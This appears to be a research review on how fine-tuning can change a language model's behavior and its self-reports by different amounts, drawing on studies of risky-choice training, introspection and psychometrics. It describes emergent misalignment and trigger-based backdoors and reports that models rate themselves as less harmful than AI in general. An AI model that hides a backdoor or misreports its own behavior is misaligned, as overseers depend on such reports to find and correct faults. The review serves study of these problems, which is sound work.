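# Dissociations between fine-tuned behavior and self-report in language models

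## How fine-tuning can change both what a model does and what it says about itself

Fine-tuning, the further training of a language model that already works, can change how the model behaves. It can also change how the model describes itself. Often the two changes go together. When they do not, the result is a dissociation: a case where training changes behavior and self-report by clearly different amounts or in opposite directions. Self-report means what a model says about its own behavior or traits when asked, with no examples of that behavior in the prompt. ("Says" is shorthand. The model outputs text in reply to a question that addresses it as "you".)

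The match between self-report and behavior matters because a questionnaire takes minutes, while a proper behavioral evaluation requires many test tasks. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, point out that anyone who uses the questionnaire as a substitute assumes that one disposition underlies both what the model says and what it does.

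### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning continues training such a model on a much smaller set of examples, often a few hundred or a few thousand prompts with the desired answers. For each example, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the desired answer more probable.

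Researchers often leave the original weights alone and train a small addition, a LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, which turns an input vector x into an output vector h = Wx. With the adapter in place, the layer computes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Training changes only A and B and leaves W frozen. B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and α is a constant that scales the adapter's contribution. Keeping the adapter's rank, r, small reduces the number of trainable values from dk to r(d + k). For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix and a rank of 1, the number falls from 16 million to 8,000.

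Rank also limits how complex the change can be. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column, so Ax is one number, and the adapter adds that number times B (and the constant) to the layer's output. The adapter can therefore only move the output along one fixed line, by an amount that depends on the input.

### Activations and steering vectors

The vectors x and h are activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt to predict the next token. Activations vary from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same. Researchers can record activations or alter them while the model runs. A steering vector is a fixed vector v that they add to the activations at some layer to shift the model's outputs, so that h becomes h + cv, where c sets the strength of the change.

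One way to get such a vector is by subtraction. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and used the difference as a vector for "all caps". Another way is to train the vector directly on examples, much as one trains weights. Steering is useful for comparing what a model says about itself with what it does because, as Kocielnik and colleagues note, an experimenter can add the same vector at the same strength while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it performs a task.

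### Emergent misalignment and backdoors

Fine-tuning can change behavior unrelated to its training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security vulnerability that the answer didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks held back from training. It also began to assert that AIs should enslave humans and to give harmful advice in response to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Broadly harmful behavior that follows fine-tuning on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment.

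In one control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but had the user in each example ask for vulnerable code outright, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned. They therefore suspect that the broad misalignment depends on the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples. If that is right, a few thousand pieces of code can shift something like the character that the model's outputs express, and such a shift might well show up in the model's self-descriptions too.

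The same researchers also produced models that misbehave only when the user's message contains a particular trigger, such as a specific word. This kind of trained behavior is called a backdoor. Without the trigger, the model can appear ordinary.

### The risky-choice experiment

The founding study of self-report after fine-tuning, *Tell me about yourself*, came from much the same group. Jan Betley and colleagues published it in January 2025, and its simplest experiment has become the standard one.

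The training set has 288 questions, each with a safe option and a risky one. A typical question offers two memes to post online. Meme A is certain to get 100 likes, and Meme B will get either 1,000 likes or none. The model must answer with a single letter. To train a risk-taking model, researchers always mark the gamble as the desired answer, which is B in this example. They randomly vary whether the gamble is A or B, so favoring one letter would not help. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) stress in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that no label identifies the risky option, so the model has to work that out from the options themselves.

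Then the researchers ask the model about itself in a new conversation that contains no gambles. In an example Lindsey gives from the founding study, they asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" and the model answered, "Risk-seeking". No training text had described the model.

Models fine-tuned to follow an unstated policy, such as taking risks or writing insecure code, can describe that policy without being trained to report on themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this finding with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. Some questions asked for one word, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety. Another asked it to rate its risk predisposition from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). The share of answers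 that matched the training was 1.00, both with a rank-32 adapter on every layer and with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer.

A perfect score on these questions is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing between "risk" and "safety" would be right half the time. Reversing the experiment gives stronger evidence. When researchers take the same 288 questions and mark the safe option as the desired answer, the resulting model reports a preference for safety. The two versions differ only in the answer letters, so the wording of the questions cannot explain why the two models describe themselves differently.

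In a harder setting, Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned a larger Gemma model to play Make Me Say, a game in which it must get its conversation partner to say a target word without using the word itself or revealing the aim. They then asked the model which word it wanted the user to say. Some questions offered a list of ten words, while others asked for a dictionary definition of the word or a film title containing it, so guessing would rarely succeed. With adapters on all layers, 72% of the answers fitted when the target was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring". With a single rank-1 adapter, the figures were 66% and 56%. They also trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to write insecure code, then asked it about the security of its code. Its answers fitted 82% of the time with adapters on all layers and 85% with a single rank-1 adapter.

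Self-reports can also shift back when further fine-tuning partly reverses a change in behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, made GPT-4.1 models harmful by fine-tuning, then partly reversed the change in most of them with a second round. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round and less harmful after the second.

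### What the finding is, and what the name leaves open

The risky-choice result is an instance of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model's answer to a prompt depends on conclusions from its training data, but neither the data nor the reasoning steps are in the prompt. Wang and colleagues describe several cases that don't involve self-knowledge. In one, researchers trained a model on the distances and directions between an unnamed "City 12345" and various known cities. The model could then name the real city, although no single training example was enough to identify it.

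When the conclusion concerns the model's own behavior, researchers call this behavioral self-awareness: the model accurately reports a behavior that training showed only by example and never described. The term doesn't imply consciousness, nor does it require the report to depend on whatever produces the behavior. Lindsey treats that dependence as a separate condition, grounding, and gives an example of accuracy without it. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) because its developers trained it to say so, and not because it inspected its own workings. Behavioral self-awareness can't arise this way, since training never supplies the description, but further experiments are needed to show whether the report is grounded.

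### Why the link is surprising

Fine-tuning reduces the sum of −log P(a | q) over the 288 training questions, where q is a question, a is the letter of the gamble, and P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives to that letter. Every term depends only on the probability of a letter, so training neither rewards accurate self-descriptions nor penalizes false ones. A model that always picked the gamble would do equally well whether it called itself timid or bold.

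So the description has to draw on what the model learned before fine-tuning, for example that people who choose a gamble on 1,000 likes or nothing over a guaranteed 100 are risk-takers. Wang and colleagues propose that the original model has a general representation of risk, which many of its computations use, and that fine-tuning in effect adds a single steering vector that pushes activations toward it. The choice and the self-description would then shift together because both depend on that representation.

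The risky-choice experiment alone does not seem to settle whether the model's self-reports involve introspection. The reports are so simple that a general tilt toward risk from fine-tuning would be enough to produce them, and the model may say "risk-seeking" simply because the question was about risk. Lindsey describes a similar problem. If researchers stimulate the neurons that make a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may reply that it is thinking about love without having recognized anything about its own state. Lindsey nevertheless reads the risk results as evidence that the reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

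More detailed reports are harder to explain away. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Lindsey summarizes, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options according to randomly generated weights on the options' attributes, and the models could then state the weights with some accuracy. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models. They invented 100 characters, among them a Gregor Samsa who is shopping for a washing machine, and gave each one five random weights, on things like noise and price. An option's value to the character is the weighted sum of its five attributes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model sees only pairs of options and the choice that the character would make. Later, in a separate conversation, it has to state the weights as numbers. A general tilt toward one concept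 cannot produce five correct numbers, and common sense about washing machines is no help when the weights are random. (The model is reporting on choices that it makes for a character, so this is self-report in a slightly stretched sense.)

Atkinson and colleagues then measured how closely the weights implied by the model's choices correlated with the true weights, and how closely the weights it reported correlated with those implied by its choices. At an early point in training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the first correlation was already 0.82, but the second was only 0.25. With three times as much training on choices alone, the first rose to 0.92 and the second to 0.83. The model came to report its weights accurately without any training on reports, but later than it learned to choose well.

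The link can therefore fail, even in a setting where it eventually holds. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that it also weakens when the behavior depends on a trigger. Kocielnik and colleagues list three explanations that fit the outward evidence of such failures equally well. Behavior and self-report may rest on different internal representations, so that changing one does not change the other. They may rest on a single representation, which later computations turn into an action in one setting and a statement in another, not always faithfully. Or the questionnaire and the task may never have put the model into comparable states, in which case the gap is a product of the test. The outward evidence alone therefore does not show that separate internal pathways produced the behavior and the self-report.

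## What counts as a dissociation and how it is measured

To establish a dissociation, researchers need four measurements: the original model's behavior and self-report, and the same two after fine-tuning. Call the behavior B₀ before training and B₁ after it, and the self-report S₀ and S₁. The changes to compare are then

ΔB = B₁ − B₀ and ΔS = S₁ − S₀

In the risky-choice experiment, B could be the percentage of new questions on which the model picks the gamble, and S could be the model's rating of its own risk predisposition from 0 to 100. Suppose the original model scores 40 on both. The invented scores below show how fine-tuning might change B and S.

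| What changes | Behavior after training (B₁) | Self-report after training (S₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 85 |
| Only the behavior | 90 | 42 |
| Only the self-report | 41 | 85 |
| Neither | 41 | 42 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 90 | 15 |

Every row except "Both" and "Neither" shows a dissociation. A double dissociation requires two cases, one where only the behavior changes and one where only the self-report changes.

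Studies have found both agreement and disagreement between behavior and self-report. Vaugrante and colleagues found that their models' self-ratings and harmfulness rose and fell together. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning raised compliance with a set of constraints from 4% to 90%, while the score for reporting those constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

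Changes in behavior and self-report are often measured in different units. A self-rating of 60 out of 100 for risk is not a prediction that the model will gamble on 60% of questions, so a 50-point rise in behavior alongside a 30-point rise in the rating may not be a mismatch. The convincing cases are those where one measure changes a lot and the other barely changes or moves in the opposite direction. Even then, a rating may stay the same only because it was already at the lowest possible value and couldn't fall. Small tests are also noisy. With 20 questions and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points.

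### Gaps in level, gaps in change and weak correlations

A gap in level is a mismatch, at one moment, between what a model does and what it says it does. Suppose two fine-tuned models both gamble on 80% of questions and estimate that they gamble on 60%. Before training, the first gambled on 40% and estimated 20%, so its estimate rose as much as its behavior. The second gambled on 60% and estimated 60%, so its behavior rose but its estimate did not change. Only the second model shows a dissociation, and tests run only after training could not distinguish it from the first.

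A weak correlation between self-report and behavior is another kind of result. Researchers compute the correlation across several models, or across several situations for one model, to see whether higher self-reports go with more of the behavior. It doesn't measure whether self-reports are too high or too low overall, since subtracting 20 points from every self-report would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't require any training. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) uses the word "dissociation" for its finding that models' stable self-reported traits don't consistently predict their behavior in later tasks. This weak correlation doesn't show whether any particular round of training changed self-report or behavior without changing the other.

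Correlations also depend heavily on which answers researchers allow, so a weak correlation means little without a list of the permitted answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once from abstract questions about which of two values matters more and once from choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B always had to choose a side, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas lowered the correlation to zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values.

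### What each question format requires

A slight preference for one word can decide a model's answer to a yes/no question, so a general tendency to agree (acquiescence) can be mistaken for self-knowledge. Researchers guard against this by wording some items the opposite way. When Contreras (2026) gave models a standard human personality inventory in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, acquiescence made the full extraversion scale nearly useless (its internal consistency was 0.17, where 1 is perfect).

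Rating scales record degree as well as direction, but it's usually obvious which end looks better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer as 50 invented characters, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. With ratings, the second instruction shifted scores in a flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With forced choices between two equally flattering statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were statistically significant. However, the forced choices recovered the characters' intended personalities somewhat less well. Because the models were told to look good, the experiment shows how easily ratings can be distorted, but not how much they are distorted by default.

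Asking a model how often it would do something is harder than asking it to predict its answer to one particular prompt, because it has to summarize many situations. Lindsey describes a dispute about what success at predicting single answers means. Models fine-tuned to predict their own answers do better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same answers, which suggests that they have information about themselves that the other models lack. Critics reply that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and each model is most similar to itself.

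Training a model to predict its next answer doesn't seem to teach it how often it behaves in particular ways. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 30,000 examples to predict properties of its next answer, such as its second word. Its accuracy on new categories rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its estimates of how often it does various things and the actual frequencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the network already computes the next answer while processing the prompt, so training only has to connect that computation to the reply, whereas no single pass through the network contains a rate across situations. They did not look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

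Two formats that seem to measure the same thing can also rank models quite differently. Contreras tested models on 12 kinds of behavior in two formats, one measuring agreement with statements and the other offering four possible responses to scenarios. The average correlation between the two was −0.07. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that formats can give conflicting results even within a set of models fine-tuned to be harmful.

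The text around a question can also affect how a model describes itself. Chat models normally receive a conversation inside a chat template, which marks where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small chat models self-related questions, such as "What does it feel like to be you?", with and without the template. With the template, 53% of the answers contained disclaimers like "I'm just an AI", and 1% described feelings or other experiences. Without it, 36% contained disclaimers and 15% described experiences. The corresponding base models, which had not been trained as assistants, gave disclaimers in 12% of their answers.

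Maczan also computed a steering vector for disclaimers in three of the models. Adding it without the template raised the disclaimer rate to at least its level with the template. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 52% to 75%, the same as with the template. A random vector of the same size had little effect on two of the models but cut disclaimers in the third by 25 points, so the control was not entirely neutral. The study did not test whether the models' self-descriptions were accurate. Still, comparing the original model without the template to the fine-tuned model with it could show a change in self-description that fine-tuning did not cause.

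### Ruling out other sources of a correct self-report

Even if a model's self-report matches its behavior, the model may have no knowledge specific to itself. Several controls help test whether it does.

The simplest control is the original model. Atkinson and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning on preferences, all but their smallest models described the weights behind their choices more accurately than chance. They attribute this to common sense guiding both the choices and the descriptions. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025) rules this out in its fine-tuning experiment by using random weights.

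A second possibility is that the model can infer the answer from the question alone. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reexamined an experiment in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models. Singh and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot reproduce. They don't think this is enough for introspection in a strong sense, since any ordinary task uses internal states.

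Researchers can also ask the model the same question about AI systems in general. If fine-tuning on gambles makes a model describe itself and "a typical AI assistant" as equally risk-seeking, the fine-tuning may have made it favor risk-related answers in general. If G is the answer about AI in general, the part of the change in self-report that is specific to the model is ΔS − ΔG.

Another test compares a model's answers about itself with other models' answers about it. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about their own behavior and on the same kind of data about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict it better than explanations by models from other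 families did, even stronger ones. Access to its own written reasoning may account for some of this advantage, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the first study tested trained predictions and the second tested explanations, and an own-model advantage in one task doesn't guarantee one in another.

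Finally, the noise ceiling is the highest correlation to expect between two noisy measures. If R_B and R_S are the reliabilities of the behavior and self-report measures (roughly, the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself), even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about √(R_B × R_S). With perfectly reliable self-reports and a reliability of 0.31 for behavior, the ceiling is 0.56, so an observed correlation of 0.4 would be fairly good.

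### Direct self-reports from released models

Blandfort and Pawar applied most of these controls together. They used nine evaluations covering demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to a user's pushback, cheating for points, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, harmful acts such as blackmail, and two aspects of how a customer-service agent handles forbidden requests. Six of their 12 models were smaller ones. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

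The pushback test shows how it worked. A model answers multiple-choice questions on a subject such as law, and the user then insists on a different option. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject. Separately they described the situation and asked, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" change your answer? They then correlated the estimates with the measured rates across subjects. (Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject. A constant answer like this has no correlation with anything, so they scored it as zero.)

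The correlation between direct self-report and behavior, averaged over models and evaluations, was +0.04. In a version that gave the models more help, they saw the exact test questions before estimating their own rates.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about AI in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
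| Exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the noise. The +0.35 is more striking because it comes from models describing themselves, with no reference to the model whose behavior was being predicted. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behavior, the answers correlated with the model's own behavior at +0.27 and with other models' behavior at +0.25. Giving a model its own measured record raised its correlation to only +0.19, while another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same record.

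One might object that these models behave too similarly for there to be anything personal to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share of the measurable variation as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. For factual accuracy the share was only about 0.04, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. For the customer-service evaluations it went as high as 0.97. There was plenty to know in those evaluations, and self-report still had almost no correlation with behavior. (For long tasks, even the more generous version showed only the opening situation, so part of that failure may reflect how hard the tasks are to forecast.)

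The models may have a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for the average behavior of other models, the estimates based on exact questions still correlated with behavior at +0.12, mostly because of the tests of demographic bias and pushback. That correlation could reflect self-knowledge or just a good reading of the questions. The larger models' direct self-reports were no better than the smaller models' (a difference of +0.02), but the uncertainty ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale is possible.

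Asking models about themselves clearly made their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI in general, or 9 points below when they saw the exact questions. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher. In the tool-misuse evaluation, every model predicted in every condition that it would never misuse a tool. Such predictions make dissociations hard to measure. If a model answers 0% both before and after training, the harmful behavior may have risen without any change in the report, but the model may be stating a policy ("I would not") rather than estimating a frequency.

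Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach four models self-knowledge by fine-tuning them on records of how often each answered yes to various kinds of questions. They tested whether the models could predict their own tendency to agree. Predictions improved considerably, but training also changed the tendency itself. Qwen2.5 72B's predictions ended up matching its old behavior (correlation 0.95) better than its new behavior (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama 3.3 70B, whose behavior changed most, but their figures show the opposite, with correlations of 0.74 for the old behavior and 0.93 for the new. Because training can leave a model's self-description out of date, researchers who train a model to report on itself have to measure its behavior again afterwards.

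### Self-reports compared across 25 models

Blandfort and Pawar looked across situations, while Contreras compared models to see whether those that describe themselves as, for example, more cautious really are. Human personality tests may not suit language models, so Contreras wrote 300 new items about things chat models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The 240 rating items produced five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity.

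To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings doesn't fully explain this low correlation, since the highest correlations the noise would allow ranged from 0.55 to 0.78 across the five traits. For guardedness, which people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average.

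Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, about 71% of its ceiling, but with only 25 models the interval for that estimate included zero. Self-reported verbosity also had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

The models' self-reports were extremely consistent when they answered again, which shows that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. The results also depended on who judged the behavior. For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely significant in a single test (p = 0.04), so it needs replication. If the pattern is real, some of the many fine-tuning studies that use a language model to grade behavior may overstate how well self-report and behavior agree.

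### Released models and implanted behaviors

Both studies mainly tested released models, which their developers had already trained in many ways. Neither study's main comparison includes a B₀ or an S₀. The studies therefore establish gaps in level and weak correlations, but they can't show that a particular piece of training changed behavior without a matching change in self-report, or the reverse.

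Released models also differ from one another in many ways at once, and their developers may have trained their self-descriptions directly. Contreras suggests that this training produces a coherent "helpful assistant" self-presentation without making it match what the model does. In the risky-choice experiment, researchers implant a single known behavior and do not train the self-description. The near-zero correlations in released models therefore do not predict that an implanted behavior will go unreported. A model may well report an implanted preference for gambles correctly and still be a poor guide to how often it gives in to pushback, so a correct report of an implanted behavior is no reason to trust a released model's answers to a questionnaire.

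## Whether a dissociation proves separate pathways

Suppose fine-tuning makes a model gamble much more often, but its rating of its own appetite for risk stays the same. It is tempting to conclude that the gambling and the rating come from different parts of the network. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Training changed the behavior.
2. Training did not change the self-report.
3. If both depended on a shared pathway, meaning an internal cause behind the behavior and the report alike, training would have changed both.
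4. So the behavior and the self-report have separate pathways.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. The trouble is with the premises.

The claim that the behavior changed is usually the safest one behind a dissociation, because researchers trained for that change and can measure it on as many new questions as they like. It can still be unclear how broad the change is. If a model has learned to gamble only on two-option questions that resemble the training set, it hasn't become risk-seeking in general, and an unchanged self-rating may be fairly accurate.

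It is harder to show that the self-report did not change, because a small test can miss a small change. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, credit the psychologist John Dunn with the stronger claim that an experiment can show that something affects performance on a task, but never that it has no effect.

The argument depends most on its weakest premise, the one about shared pathways. That premise assumes that training changed the shared cause, and that a change in a shared cause must noticeably change everything that depends on it. But each output also depends on a readout, the later computation that turns an internal state into an action or a statement. If fine-tuning altered only the readout for choices, the model would gamble more and describe itself as before, even though both outputs still depended on the same internal representation of risk.

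### Four structures that could produce the result

If there is only one pathway, the model answers questions about itself using the same computation that makes its choices, for instance by working out what it would pick and reporting that. Behavior and self-report then change together, and any gap between them comes from noise or from measuring the two in different units.

In a common-cause model, a single internal signal, such as a general leaning toward risk, feeds separate readouts for choices and self-descriptions. Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism with this structure, in which fine-tuning pushes activations toward a general representation of risk. Both outputs follow the signal, but one may change a lot while the other barely changes.

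If behavior and self-report have separate pathways, training can change either one alone. If training changes both, it must have affected both pathways. Separate pathways are compatible with almost any result, but they don't explain why a model trained only to pick gambles would start calling itself a risk-taker.

Finally, the self-report may draw on general beliefs about AI assistants and not on the behavior at all. The model would then describe itself roughly as it would describe any assistant. Blandfort and Pawar's results for released models look a lot like this, since asking a model about AI in general predicted its behavior about as well as asking it about itself. This explanation fits the risky-choice experiment less well, because models trained on opposite answers to the same questions describe themselves in opposite ways. For general beliefs to explain that result, training would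 have to change what each model believes about AI assistants in general.

| Structure | Self-report after training that changes the behavior | Can one model be higher on behavior but lower on self-report than another? |
|---|---|---|
| One pathway | Changes to match | No, apart from noise |
| Common cause, two readouts | Changes in the same direction, perhaps too little to detect | No, if both readouts rise with the signal and stay fixed |
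| Two separate routes | Changes only if training also affects its route | Yes |
| General beliefs about AI assistants | Stays the same unless those beliefs change | Yes |

An unchanged self-report therefore counts against one pathway, but all three other structures allow it.

### One signal with two thresholds

An invented example shows how easily a common cause can produce a one-way dissociation. Let s be the strength of an internal leaning toward risk, and let both outputs depend on it through logistic curves, which are S-shaped and rise from 0 to 1:

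behavior rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 1)))

report rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 3)))

The behavior rate is the share of questions on which the model gambles, and the report rate is the share of self-report questions on which it calls itself risk-seeking. Each curve reaches 50% at its threshold, which is 1 for behavior and 3 for the report.

| Signal s | Behavior rate | Report rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% |
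| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 95% | 73% |

Training that raises s from 0 to 2 adds 46 points to the behavior and 22 to the report. If researchers ask 20 self-report questions before training and 20 after, they can expect about one risk-seeking answer before and five after. A standard significance test gives p = 0.18 for that difference, so they could easily conclude that the self-report had not changed. Raising s from 2 to 4 then adds 22 points to the behavior and 46 to the report. This structure would therefore produce a self-report that lags behind the behavior and then catches up, as in the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues.

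Steeper curves widen the gap, even though gambling and self-report still depend on the same signal. Multiplying both exponents by 4 makes a model at s = 2 gamble 98% of the time and describe itself as risk-seeking 2% of the time.

The size of the gap also depends on the scale. The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). In the original example, the log-odds are s − 1 for behavior and s − 3 for the report. Raising s by 2 adds 2 to each, so the dissociation appears in percentages but not in log-odds.

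Psychologists have often overlooked this problem. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) reexamined data from 37 papers that others had cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning or two systems for learning categories. The usual analysis assumes that a measured percentage changes in proportion to the hidden variable behind it, which can't be strictly true of a measure that stops at 0 and 100. In one experiment, time pressure made people rely more on whether a conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed logically. One variable, such as how strong an argument seems, could explain this apparent sign of two processes, because the results for the four types of argument, with and without time pressure, fell close to a single rising curve. When Stephens and colleagues dropped the assumption of proportionality, many of the dissociations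 in both fields disappeared.

### What a double dissociation adds

Neuropsychologists try to work out how the mind is organized from which abilities brain injuries impair or spare, and they have argued about similar inferences for decades. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) quotes an example from Tim Shallice's 1988 book. If a patient can read common words but not rare ones, nobody would propose a separate system for each, because rare words are harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) points out that a damaged knee may prevent running but not walking, though both use the knee. Self-report might likewise be harder for a language model than the fine-tuned behavior.

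In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient with the opposite pattern. In one famous pair of cases, the patient known as HM kept his short-term memory after brain surgery but couldn't form new long-term memories. That fitted the theory of the time, in which information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but committed new material to long-term memory normally, which was impossible under that theory. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both patients, since each task would have to be harder than the other.

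For fine-tuned models, too, a double dissociation is better evidence than a one-way dissociation, but it isn't proof. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) point out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can also produce a double dissociation. The steeper curves show how a single signal, s, can do this. At s = 2, a model has a behavior rate of 98% and a report rate of 2%. If one copy is trained so that s falls to 0, its behavior rate drops to 2%, while its report rate can fall by at most 2 points. If another copy is trained so that s rises to 4, its report rate rises to 98%, while its behavior rate can rise by at most 2 points.

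Shallice identified a different problem with comparing two scores within each patient. Suppose model A gambles on 60% of questions and calls itself risk-seeking on 20%, while model B scores 70% and 95%. A's gambling score is higher than its self-report score and B's is lower, which looks like a double dissociation. But B is higher than A on both measures, so it may have more of the same signal. Shallice therefore wanted each patient to do better than the other on one of the two tasks.

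In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) trained an artificial neural network to connect written words to their meanings, then damaged its connections at random. Damage in one place mostly impaired abstract words and damage in another mostly impaired concrete words, but damage in either place could produce either impairment. Malharin and colleagues tried a similar experiment with a simpler network and 100 simulated patients, removing between 10% and 80% of the connections. When they damaged the links from spelling to meaning, most patients did worse on abstract words but some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to the links within the meaning layer caused disproportionate impairment only for concrete words.

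Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, disputes the general lesson. In very small networks a single neuron can act as a module, and with that artefact removed, he finds that fully distributed networks mostly give only single dissociations. He considers the conflict with Plaut largely a matter of terminology. He still accepts that damage throughout such a network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones.

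Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, give what is probably the most practical warning for fine-tuning research. They argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network are just the two tails of a bell curve. Someone who fine-tunes dozens of models and reports the two most opposite results can expect a similar pattern. Repeating both kinds of training with new random seeds would show whether the pattern is real.

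Inferences from brain damage also rest on assumptions that may fail for fine-tuning. Davies describes the assumption that damage can remove parts of the mind but can't add new ones. Fine-tuning can add things, and a LoRA adapter is itself an addition to the weights. A dissociation might therefore reveal a route that training created and be weak evidence of how the original model was organized. Another assumption is that all healthy people have the same mental architecture. If one half of a double dissociation comes from a GPT model and the other from a small Qwen model, the two may not have been organized alike before training.

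### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, uses the order of the results but not the size of the changes. Each model is a point on a graph, with behavior on one axis and self-report on the other. If both measures depend on a single signal, and each rises with it in the same way in every model, all the points must lie on one rising curve.

Suppose behavior and self-report are both fixed functions of a single signal s, and neither falls as s rises. If model A scores higher than model B on behavior, A must have the higher s, so its self-report can't be lower than B's. This holds whatever the exact shapes of the two functions. If one model is higher than another on behavior but lower on self-report, by more than noise, the two are a crossed pair, which rules out this single-signal explanation.

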